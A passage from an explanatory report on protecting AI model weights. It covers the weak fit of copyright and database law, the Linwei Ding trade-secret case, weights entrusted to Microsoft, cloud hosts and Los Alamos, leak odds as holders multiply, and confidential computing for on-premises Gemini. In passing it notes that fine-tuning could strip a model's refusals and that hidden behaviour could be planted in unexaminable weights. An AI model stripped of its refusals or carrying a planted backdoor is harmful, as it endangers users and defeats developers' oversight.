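Copyright covers compiled programs, which, like weights, are strings of numbers that people cannot read. Supporters of copyright in weights can point to this similarity, but a compiled program is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, and there is no such text behind a set of weights.

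Wolters Kluwer considers function a more serious obstacle to copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that an expression is not original if its technical function dictates it, and a weight is an instruction that can only take the form of a number. A reasonable reply is that function does not dictate any particular set of weights, since two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights and roughly equal abilities. But those differences come from chance, not from anyone's creative choice, so this reply makes it harder to say that the weights have an author.

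Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable. Copyright does protect the small program that runs the model, because it is ordinary software, but a stranger who has copied weights doesn't need that program, since other programs can run the same weights.

Takedown notices, such as Meta's over LLaMA, often work even though copyright may not cover weights, because a website that complies protects itself from liability. If the person who posted the file formally objects, the site can restore it unless the developer sues within two or three weeks. A developer that sues risks a ruling that it has no copyright in the weights.

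### The European database right

Another possibility is a 1996 European directive that gives the maker of a database a separate 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The right does not require an author, and it applies even to people who have no contract with the maker.

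A database has to be a collection of independent items that people can access individually. Any weight in the file is easy to look up but means nothing alone. Wolters Kluwer believes weights could still qualify, because the Court of Justice has accepted a topographical map as a database and said that the items need only be of value to someone interested in them. This stretches the ruling, because it is hard to think of anyone who could use one weight the way a hiker or a rival publisher can use the position of one footpath.

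The investment test is a bigger problem. In a case about British horse racing, the court ruled that only money spent on finding and collecting existing contents counts, not money spent on creating them. Most of the cost of a model goes into creating its weights. Wolters Kluwer suggests that training reorganises information already in the data, or even that the weights already exist because they are only numbers. The first suggestion is arguable, but the second would abolish the court's distinction, because by that reasoning the contents of every digital file already exist.

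If the EU database right did cover weights, retraining a model could start a new 15-year term, and the owner could act against people who distributed adapted versions. But only individuals and companies based in the EU can hold the right. Mistral could therefore try to claim it, but Meta and OpenAI could not for models they trained in the United States. For Miqu, Mistral would have to rely on what it had spent on adapting Meta's Llama 2.

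### Whether breaking the lock is illegal

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans bypassing a measure that controls access to "a work protected under this title", and also bans selling tools for doing so. The ban would be very useful to a developer because it would apply to a customer's technician or a stranger who unlocked encrypted weights, even if they published nothing.

Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks may not cover model weights, because the lock has to protect a copyrighted work and weights may not qualify. An appeals court explained this requirement in 2004, in the printer company Lexmark's suit against a maker of chips that let other companies' toner cartridges work in its printers. The court said that if the very short program in Lexmark's own cartridges was too functional for copyright, section 1201 could not protect it either. Henderson and Lemley also expect the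 1998 law that introduced the ban to offer developers only limited help.

A developer could try to get around this by encrypting the weights together with the program that runs them, so that anyone who broke the encryption would also gain access to copyrighted software. This might work, but a court could object that the developer was using a few thousand lines of ordinary code to claim protection for a terabyte of numbers that copyright doesn't cover. The thief might also have no interest in the program.

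### The duty to protect a secret

Technical protection can still help the developer in court if section 1201 does not apply. Trade secret law protects only owners who have taken reasonable measures to keep their information secret, so a developer that did nothing to protect its weights may have no trade secret to defend. Breaking through the protection is also good evidence that someone knew they were not supposed to have the file.

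Reasonable measures to keep weights secret include confidentiality agreements, passwords, a list of people with access, and a log of who copied what. A developer that emailed unencrypted weights to hundreds of people without asking for secrecy would have a weak trade secret claim. AT&T's claim to the names in Unix failed against BSDi for much the same reason.

How much protection is reasonable depends on how the developer distributes the model. Trade secret law treats reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to see how it works, as a proper way to learn a secret. Someone who buys a phone and extracts the model stored on it probably hasn't broken that law, unless they agreed not to extract it. A developer that distributes weights to the public therefore depends much more on technical protection than one that has a signed agreement with every holder.

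Trade secret law requires reasonable protective measures, not the best available. Basic access controls and logs are cheap, and a developer needs them to have a claim at all. Confidential computing is expensive and isn't required for a claim, so only the copying it prevents can justify its cost.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, gives some idea of how much protection is enough. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that helps its AI chips run efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing immediately. Within a year he had uploaded more than 500 files.

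The trade secrets in the charges against Ding covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None were model weights, and they were closer to the know-how for training many models than to a copy of one. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that a prosecutor told the jury the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years.

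In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in the United States, so that he appeared to be at work.

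Google caught him only when he uploaded more files in December 2023. He said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, went back through its logs and found the earlier uploads. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI carried out its first search the day before that flight.

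### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and later added economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them. The prosecution could point to guards, badges, two-factor logins, monitoring of data transfers, limits on network access from China, and the confidentiality agreement Ding had signed.

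On 29 January 2026 the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of each kind, after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The verdict suggests that an owner's measures can be reasonable even if they are not strict and did not stop the thief. The logs let Google reconstruct the copying later.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but upheld his seven convictions for theft, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. But he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent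 programme in Shanghai, an important part of the prosecution's case, dates from late 2023. If the ruling stands, someone who steals first and seeks a government's support afterwards may escape the more serious charge.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each count of theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (Mint) gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Even with the larger fine, he owes about 14 months of the salary Rongshu offered him.

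In October 2026, Ding was appealing his conviction and the Justice Department was appealing the espionage acquittal, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Whom criminal law deters

Ding's losses went beyond the prison term and the payments. His lawyers told the court that he would not hold a position of trust at a technology company again, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. They had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the publicity would deter others without a prison term. Chhabria refused, partly because he thought deterrence required prison. Such a case gives an engineer with a well-paid job and a family in California good reason not to steal from his employer, if he expects the employer to notice.

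Ding's copying went undetected for about 19 months, so he could have expected not to be noticed. He also nearly left the country before the FBI acted. Someone who stole a model's weights would not need a year of uploads and could be abroad before anyone read the logs.

Prosecutors might also struggle to prove the theft charge against a leaker who wants no money. They must show that the leaker intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew the owner would be harmed. An enthusiast who posts a model for everyone to try may not have thought about economic benefit or harm to the owner.

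American courts have the least power over people who stay abroad. Intruders working for a foreign intelligence service clearly intend to benefit their government, so the espionage charge fits them better than it fitted Ding, but they are unlikely to stand trial. The United States can instead use sanctions, which do not require an arrest or a conviction. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against trade secret theft (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026).

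The main target was MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department accused of financing Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in the company, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave one of its affiliates 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital. The sanctions may include freezing American assets and restricting banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and MiraclePlus says it is trying to have them lifted. Sanctions could make other investors check more carefully where a founder's technology came from, but they can do little to a company that has already closed or to a government that wants the weights for its own use.

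## Weights entrusted to partners: cloud companies and Los Alamos

Contracts and trade secret law work best against a holder that is easy to find, has money and wants to stay in business. Cloud companies fit this description, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on machines that these companies own. In 2025 OpenAI also gave the weights of a leading model to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where an employee who copied them would risk far more than a breach of contract claim.

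### OpenAI's weights at Microsoft

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019. In January 2025, it said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's API also ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The companies revised the deal that October. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products now last until 2032. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The announcement is confusing about weights because it excludes them from "research" but counts models meant only for internal use as research. The Decoder took the exclusion to mean that Microsoft keeps its rights to weights. Glenn Lockwood, who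 keeps notes on the computing industry, also found the distinction unclear. Most likely, Microsoft can use the weights of released models until 2032 but could lose its rights to unreleased ones by 2030.

Microsoft announced that the licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026 and that OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud. More companies will probably hold OpenAI's weights as a result.

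The right to use weights is separate from possession of the file. The public summaries leave out how many copies Microsoft keeps, which of its employees can open them, and what it must do if a copy goes missing.

Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI's weights because it is already allowed to use them. As of the companies' October 2025 agreement, it also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. A leak that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would therefore have cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion. However, the agreement also lets Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, so OpenAI is trusting a potential competitor.

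### Anthropic's growing list of hosts

Anthropic rents computers from more companies than OpenAI originally did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, it has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Wall Street Journal figures of $111 billion for Google, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Training or running a model on rented chips means loading its weights onto them, so any of these six companies may hold Claude's weights at some point.

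Several of them have mixed interests. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A theft would therefore hurt them in three ways. But Anthropic warned investors that large cloud companies compete with it through their own models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is a direct rival.

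The contracts may deter theft less than their size suggests, because most of the cloud agreements are noncancelable and Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the machines. Theft would presumably give Anthropic grounds to stop paying, but losing other customers' trust is probably the stronger deterrent.

AWS's *Data protection*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud, gives some details of how Amazon keeps other companies' models. A developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the software for running and training it into an account that Amazon's own staff operate. Each developer has one such account in each region where the service is available, but cannot get into any of them. This protects Amazon's customers by preventing the developer from reading their questions, but it also prevents the developer from checking for itself who has opened its model.

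*Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes an Amazon system for running models that gives the company's own staff no way to sign in to the machines. The system accepts only signed software updates, and the parts that handle weights rely on attestation, a signed statement from the machine about the software it is running. These measures make theft by a single employee much harder, but they offer less protection against Amazon itself, which designed the system, approves the updates and owns the buildings.

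In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, on the forum LessWrong, a critic called Habryka asked Anthropic whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract Claude's weights if their senior executives supported the attempt. A representative of Anthropic had already told him that its ASL-3 protections, the security standard it applies to more dangerous models, also covered cloud machines, but the representative could not discuss specific partnerships. Unless the hardware is built to keep its owner from accessing the weights, Anthropic is relying on these companies' incentives as well as their security.

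An individual employee may be the more likely thief. Anthropic's prospectus warns that states could try to take its models and that spies could get jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such spies could also apply for jobs at the organizations that host its models.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory does much of the research behind American nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory announced that it would share the model with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and that Venado would move to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

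OpenAI set some conditions of its own. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it promised that the nuclear security work would get a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Microsoft was to help with the installation.

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May, in locked metal briefcases and accompanied by armed security. The model was then one of OpenAI's most capable. Vox reporter Joshua Keating visited the laboratory the following January.

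Carrying the weights by hand kept them off every network between OpenAI and Los Alamos, so stealing them on the way would have required taking them from the courier. The briefcases protected the weights only until they were installed on a machine run by the laboratory's staff. OpenAI, the laboratory and its parent agency did not say in their announcements whether the weights are encrypted there, who may copy them or when the laboratory has to delete them.

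At first, scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Vox reports that the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August so it could work with weapons data. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) lists studies of ageing plutonium and protection against biological threats among the new uses.

### Why the laboratory is a good place to trust

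Scientists at the three laboratories send questions to o3 from their desks, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Only the people who run Venado would normally have reason to handle the weights. OpenAI can therefore let thousands of people use the model while trusting far fewer with the weights.

Those few have a lot to lose. Workers on classified systems go through background checks, and anyone who loses a security clearance usually loses the job too. Criminal law is also simpler to apply to them than it was to Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose espionage convictions failed for lack of proof about his intentions. A storage device used with a classified machine normally counts as classified, so someone who carried one home could face prosecution even if the weights were not a trade secret and nobody made money from them.

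Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so an outside hacker cannot simply log in and send the weights away. An insider would have to get them past the guards. The laboratory also has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's property if it wants the next model.

The history of Los Alamos is a warning against trusting these safeguards too much. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work on the atomic bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the authorities did not arrest him until 1950. He acted out of political conviction rather than for money, and neither guards nor the threat of prison stopped him. A vetted employee with similarly strong convictions could leak model weights and would have much less material to carry out.

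A trusted holder may also keep the weights safe but disagree with the developer about how to use them. Anthropic supplied a version of Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks under a 2025 contract worth up to $200 million. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* says the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. Anthropic engineers on the project could also monitor requests. When the two sides could not agree on new terms, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to label the company a supply chain risk. The contract is not public, and this account relies partly on unnamed sources. But it suggests that a developer has less bargaining power with a government than with a cloud company, because a government can retaliate in ways a commercial partner cannot.

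### What isolation costs the people who use the model

In its first year, Venado helped researchers study new materials, disease treatments and the electricity grid. Vox reports that moving it to the classified network cut off a number of these projects, and that this was a major reason for plans to open two more supercomputers in summer 2026, one of them for less secret research. Such a machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lasts about three to five years.

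The laboratory had always intended to move Venado, and did so because of its own nuclear secrets, so the need to protect o3 does not explain all of this. Guards, clearances and an isolated network that the government was paying for anyway also protected OpenAI's weights. A hospital that wanted the same protection for a confidential model would have to pay for all of it.

Updates are slower too. On 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model". Vox's account of Keating's visit five months later mentions no newer model on the machine, although officials might not have told a reporter about one. Three weeks is not long, but a customer on an isolated network has to wait for each new model to be delivered and installed, whereas an ordinary customer gets it as soon as the developer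 offers it.

Customers care about having recent models. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A weapons laboratory may be happy to use an older model that it has tested carefully, but a software company probably would not be if its competitors had the new one.

Customers who use a model through a cloud company avoid most of these problems, since the cloud company can install updates over its own network. But the developer takes on some of the risk. Anthropic told investors that customer identity checks vary across the channels where it sells Claude, which could make misuse harder to prevent.

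### From five holders to a hundred

Careful selection becomes less effective as the number of holders grows, as with the researchers who received LLaMA. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* organisations keep it safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody has measured *p* for model weights, so the 1 per cent used here is only an illustration.

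| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year, at 1 per cent each | In five years, at 1 per cent each | In one year, at 0.1 per cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 per cent | 22 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 20 | 18 per cent | 63 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent | 10 per cent |

The risk of a leak depends as much on how long partners keep the weights as on how many partners have them. Twenty organisations that keep the weights for five years are as likely to leak them as 100 that keep them for one year. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by requiring partners to delete old models, provided the partners comply.

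To make 100 holders as safe as five, the developer would have to reduce each holder's yearly risk of a leak from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. A technical lock that halved each holder's risk would still leave a 39 per cent chance of a leak within a year.

In practice, some holders are riskier than others, and their risks are not independent. If four careful holders each have a 0.1 per cent risk of a leak in a year and a fifth has a 5 per cent risk, the total is about 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the fifth. The developer would gain far more by improving or dropping that partner than by improving security at the other four. Holders may also share a weakness, such as a flaw in the same software, which could expose all their copies at once. Shared weaknesses make leaks more likely to happen together, so for the same average risk per holder, the chance of at least one leak in a year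 is lower than the table shows. This reduction matters little if the flaw also raises every holder's risk.

The table probably also understates the risk of adding holders, because it treats the hundredth as being as reliable as the fifth. A developer is likely to start with partners such as Microsoft or a weapons laboratory, which have large security teams and a great deal to lose. Later customers will include smaller organisations with fewer guards and less money to cover the losses from a leak. A single employee of an early Mistral customer leaked Miqu.

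## Gemini on a customer's own server: weights locked by confidential computing

A developer has the least reason to trust small or unfamiliar customers with a readable copy of its weights. A technical lock could let these customers run the model without being able to copy it. OpenAI proposed such a lock in 2024, and Google now uses one to offer its Gemini models on servers in customers' buildings.

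### OpenAI's proposal and the charge of DRM

Some valuable secrets can stay offline most of the time, as cryptocurrency reserves and the master keys behind website certificates do. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) pointed out that model weights are different, because a model is of little use unless it is running somewhere its users can reach.

The first of OpenAI's six proposed measures was to extend confidential computing to GPUs, the graphics processors that run large models. Weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto a GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt the weights. OpenAI conceded that the technology was immature and that older versions for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, confidential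 computing on GPUs became possible only in 2023.

OpenAI was mainly concerned with keeping weights away from cloud engineers and technicians in data centres. On a server in a customer's building, confidential computing looks a lot like DRM. The customer owns the machine but can't read the weights stored on it, and can run them only with someone else's permission. Muffett, the security engineer who compared weights to Unix, includes confidential computing among the measures he considers useless for frontier models.

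Muffett's comparison with ripped music does not hold here, because a song is harder to protect than a model. A copy-protected song must eventually be played, and a machine can record whatever the listener hears. A model's customer needs only the answers, so the weights never have to leave the protected memory. A rival can use the answers for distillation, but that does not produce a copy of the weights.

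DRM's critics also object to losing control of their own machines, and the comparison with DRM is fairer on this point. OpenAI's proposal would not stop a GPU's owner from running other models on it. But a chip that can prove what software it is running could also help a manufacturer or government restrict what people run. Whether such restrictions are a danger or a useful safeguard depends on who sets them.

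### From encrypted file to answer

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running, when a machine would normally hold them unencrypted. A typical system works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them out. A courier, a burglar who takes the disk or an employee who copies the file gets nothing usable.
2. As the server starts, the hardware measures the protected software by calculating a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one byte of the software changes. An administrator who adds a command to save the weights to a disk will therefore produce a different hash.
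3. In attestation, the processor signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip. The developer's key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved software. It also sends a new random number for the processor to sign each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply. This excludes altered software and computers that only pretend to have a secure processor.
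4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved program can open. Someone listening on the customer's network cannot read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that this hides them from the computer's main operating system, from unauthorised administrators and from the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones.
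6. Users send questions and receive answers through an ordinary interface, without any access to the weights.

A large model also needs GPUs, so the program has to check that each GPU is genuine and encrypt the data it sends there. Not all AI chips support this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, considers two designs: an AI chip with its own protection, and an unprotected chip connected to a protected program on the main processor. Anthropic has been exploring a small, secure program that loads and runs the model, partly because some chips lack their own protection.

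*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of these systems still depend on the hardware manufacturer, and so does a developer whose weights are on the machine. A flaw in the approved software could also leak the weights, since attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has bugs. Someone who has the server can also attack the hardware physically, which is a greater risk in a customer's building than in a guarded data centre.

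### Google's connected server

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on other organisations' premises. One form stays connected to Google, and an "air-gapped" form has no connection to the internet. In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini would be available on both. Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that organisations that had to keep their data on their own premises could previously choose only open-source models.

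The public documentation is most detailed for the connected version. The customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, two Intel processors and other exactly specified parts, and Gemini will not run on any other hardware. A Google technician then installs the software on site. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for maintaining the hardware, while Google manages the software.

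The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which are virtual computers with protected memory. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes this as protecting both the weights and the customer's prompts. The server has to prove continually to Google that it is running the approved software. It does this through an Intel attestation service, for which the customer needs its own subscription. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud.

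This regular check gives Google a power few software sellers have had. If Google discovers that a customer is attacking the server, or that the chips have a serious flaw, it can presumably stop approving the machine and so shut it down within about half an hour. That would limit how long an attacker could work on a running machine, but it would not recover weights already extracted.

### The appliance Cirrascale announced

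In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, gave most of the details in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The appliance is a Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, which a customer can keep in its own building or in one of Cirrascale's data centres. Driggers said it could run without a connection to the internet or Google.

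He also told VentureBeat that the model exists only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to return the server to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

Driggers's claims about the violation marker and volatile memory do not appear in Google's description of its connected server or in Cirrascale's press release. They may well be accurate, since Driggers's company sells the machine, but they are a reseller's account of Google's security. Google's connected server has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, for its confidential virtual machines. If the disconnected server is similar, the obvious way to reconcile this with Driggers's account is that the readable weights exist only in memory while an encrypted copy stays on disk. Otherwise the disconnected server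 would need the model delivered again after every power cut.

Driggers did not explain how a disconnected server gets its key. A technician could authorise the server during installation, or Google could supply a signed file that names the machine and gives an expiry date, which the server can check without contacting anyone. Either method would give Google less control, because it could not withdraw permission from a disconnected server before the expiry date. The server would also be slow to receive fixes for newly discovered flaws.

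To install a new version of Gemini, the customer can briefly connect the server to Google over a private line. If the customer can never allow a connection, Cirrascale will erase the server, take it away and bring another with the new model. This is slow and presumably expensive, but it leaves no old machine behind for someone to attack.

Cirrascale offers pricing per user, per token, or at a flat rate per server. Customers can also buy the hardware and pay for Gemini as a service. The smallest order is one server, which the customer does not share with others. VentureBeat did not report any prices.

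### How much of Gemini the customer gets

Driggers called the product "full blown Gemini", with nothing missing, and Cirrascale promises "no capability compromise" on its product page. Google's connected version is more limited. Its documentation lists one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line and can handle about 128,000 tokens at a time. Shirodkar had advertised a million tokens when announcing the service.

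By July 2026 Google was selling Gemini 3.5 Flash to Indian companies from its own cloud, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). The connected server's model was more than a year old by then. If the best open-weight models are about six months behind the closed ones, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, some of them were probably already better than it. A customer would then have been accepting locked weights to use a model no better than one it could download for free. Cirrascale's appliance may run a newer model, but neither VentureBeat's article nor the press release names the version.

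Driggers also said the appliance differs from Google's own service because Google does not own the hardware. But customers buy the hardware for Google's connected version too, so this distinction is weaker than it sounds. The more important difference is that Cirrascale's server can reportedly work offline.

It is unclear whether the appliance became generally available. VentureBeat reported that it was entering preview in April, with general availability expected in June or July, but Cirrascale's press release described Gemini as already available on its platform. Google had announced general availability for Gemini on its air-gapped product in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), but NVIDIA said the version for its newer Blackwell GPUs was still in preview in April 2026.

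The connected version entered public preview in September 2025 and was still in preview in late July 2026. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* allows preview customers to use it only for testing. They may not use it in their business or show its output to anyone outside their organization.

### What the protection costs in speed and money

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured how much confidential computing slows language models. On Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, it reduced tokens produced per second by 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs.

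They also ran Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel processors without a GPU. Protection reduced output by less than 10 per cent and increased the delay by less than 20 per cent. Ordinary processors run large models much more slowly than GPUs, but the researchers found that these processors could be cheaper for some protected workloads.

Confidential computing slows GPUs only slightly because most of the work runs at the same speed. The H100 blocks outside access to the memory in its own package rather than encrypting it, and encrypts the data that travels between the GPU and the main processor. Once the weights are loaded, that traffic consists largely of questions, answers and instructions, which are small compared with the model. A model spread across eight GPUs also has to send data between them, so the H100 result may not hold for Google's server. Nvidia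 claims that Blackwell is almost equally fast with and without protection.

If a server produces 4 to 8 per cent fewer tokens for the same money, each token costs about 4.2 to 8.7 per cent more. On a hypothetical $500,000 server, the customer would lose $20,000 to $40,000 worth of capacity. This loss applies only when the server is fully busy, so a company that uses half the server's capacity would probably not notice it.

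The other expenses could easily be larger. A customer that already has GPUs may have to buy a second set because its own server is not on Google's list. A customer that cannot tolerate a long interruption needs a spare server, which doubles the hardware bill and would cost more than ten times as much as an 8 per cent slowdown.

Heavy users may still save money. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) describes a flat licence for each server, with no charge per token. One Dell developer used a billion tokens in a day and ran up a $3,400 cloud bill, according to Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*. But Dell sells the servers, and without a public price for the Gemini licence, it is impossible to say how much use would make the flat fee cheaper.

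### What the customer gains

A hospital can search patient records, or a bank can analyse its trades, with a closed model running on a machine in its own building. Driggers also hopes to sell to companies in small countries that forbid sending data abroad and have no Google data centre. Because no other customer uses the server, response times should be steadier than on a public service.

Confidential computing can protect the customer's data as well as the developer's weights. If Cirrascale runs the server in its own data centre, the protected memory should keep Cirrascale's staff from reading the customer's questions. The customer can also check the attestation, but a matching hash shows only that the server is running the software Google approved. Unless the customer or an auditor can examine that software, the customer has to trust Google's description of what it does with the data.

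These benefits should be compared with the customer's alternatives. EMI could sell the same song with or without a lock, so its customers gained nothing from the lock. Google, however, may be unwilling to put readable Gemini weights in hundreds of buildings. NVIDIA credits confidential computing and the speed of its chips with making it possible to run Gemini on customers' premises. If that is right, the customer's alternatives are Gemini in Google's cloud or an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos shows that a developer will sometimes deliver weights and rely on trust and guards to protect them, but few customers can offer the same assurances as a nuclear weapons laboratory.

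### What the customer gives up

The customer can test how Gemini behaves, as any cloud customer can, but it can't examine the weights to find out why the model gave a bad answer or whether somebody has planted hidden behaviour in it. This is a minor loss for a company that only wants summaries of documents, but it might matter more to a regulator that has to approve a model for medical decisions.

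The customer also cannot freely alter the model. Shirodkar recommends supplying it with relevant company documents along with each question, which he says removes the need for further training. This works well when the model lacks facts, but less well when it needs a new skill or a specialised style. The restriction is partly a limit of current products, since a developer could allow further training inside the protected memory. Google promises confidential fine-tuning as well as confidential use on TPU 8tx, its newest AI chip system, according to *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026). Google would still have to decide which changes to permit, because a customer that could train the model on anything could also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

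Repairs are likely to be harder than on an ordinary server. If Driggers is right about the violation marker, a technician who replaces the wrong part could put the machine out of use until somebody collects it and delivers another. A resentful employee could do the same on purpose, which would be more disruptive than unplugging an ordinary server, since the customer can plug that back in.

The connected version also makes a local machine depend on a distant one. Suppose a hospital has four three-hour internet outages a year. Gemini shuts down after the first half hour of each outage, so the hospital loses ten hours of use, or about 0.1 per cent of the year. That is a small fraction, but it falls when staff cannot use cloud services either and most need a local system.

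Google could also discontinue the product, go to court with the customer over a bill, or have to obey new sanctions against the customer's country. A connected server would then stop within the hour, while a disconnected one might run until its permission expired or the power failed. The customer would keep its expensive GPUs and could probably use them for open models, but it would have to rebuild and retest everything that relied on Gemini. Music buyers faced much the same risk when a seller could close the server that unlocked their songs, although a large company can negotiate a notice period before it signs. An open-weight model avoids the problem because nobody can switch off a copy that the customer already has.

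Google's lock is far more respectable than Sony BMG's rootkit because it runs on a machine bought for the purpose and Google publishes the conditions in advance. The connected server still sends performance measurements to a monitoring service in Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). As with earlier copy protection, though, a thief who managed to extract the weights would escape the inconvenience and could run them on any suitable hardware, without regular checks, a certified server or a technician's visit.

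### Misuse behind the customer's walls

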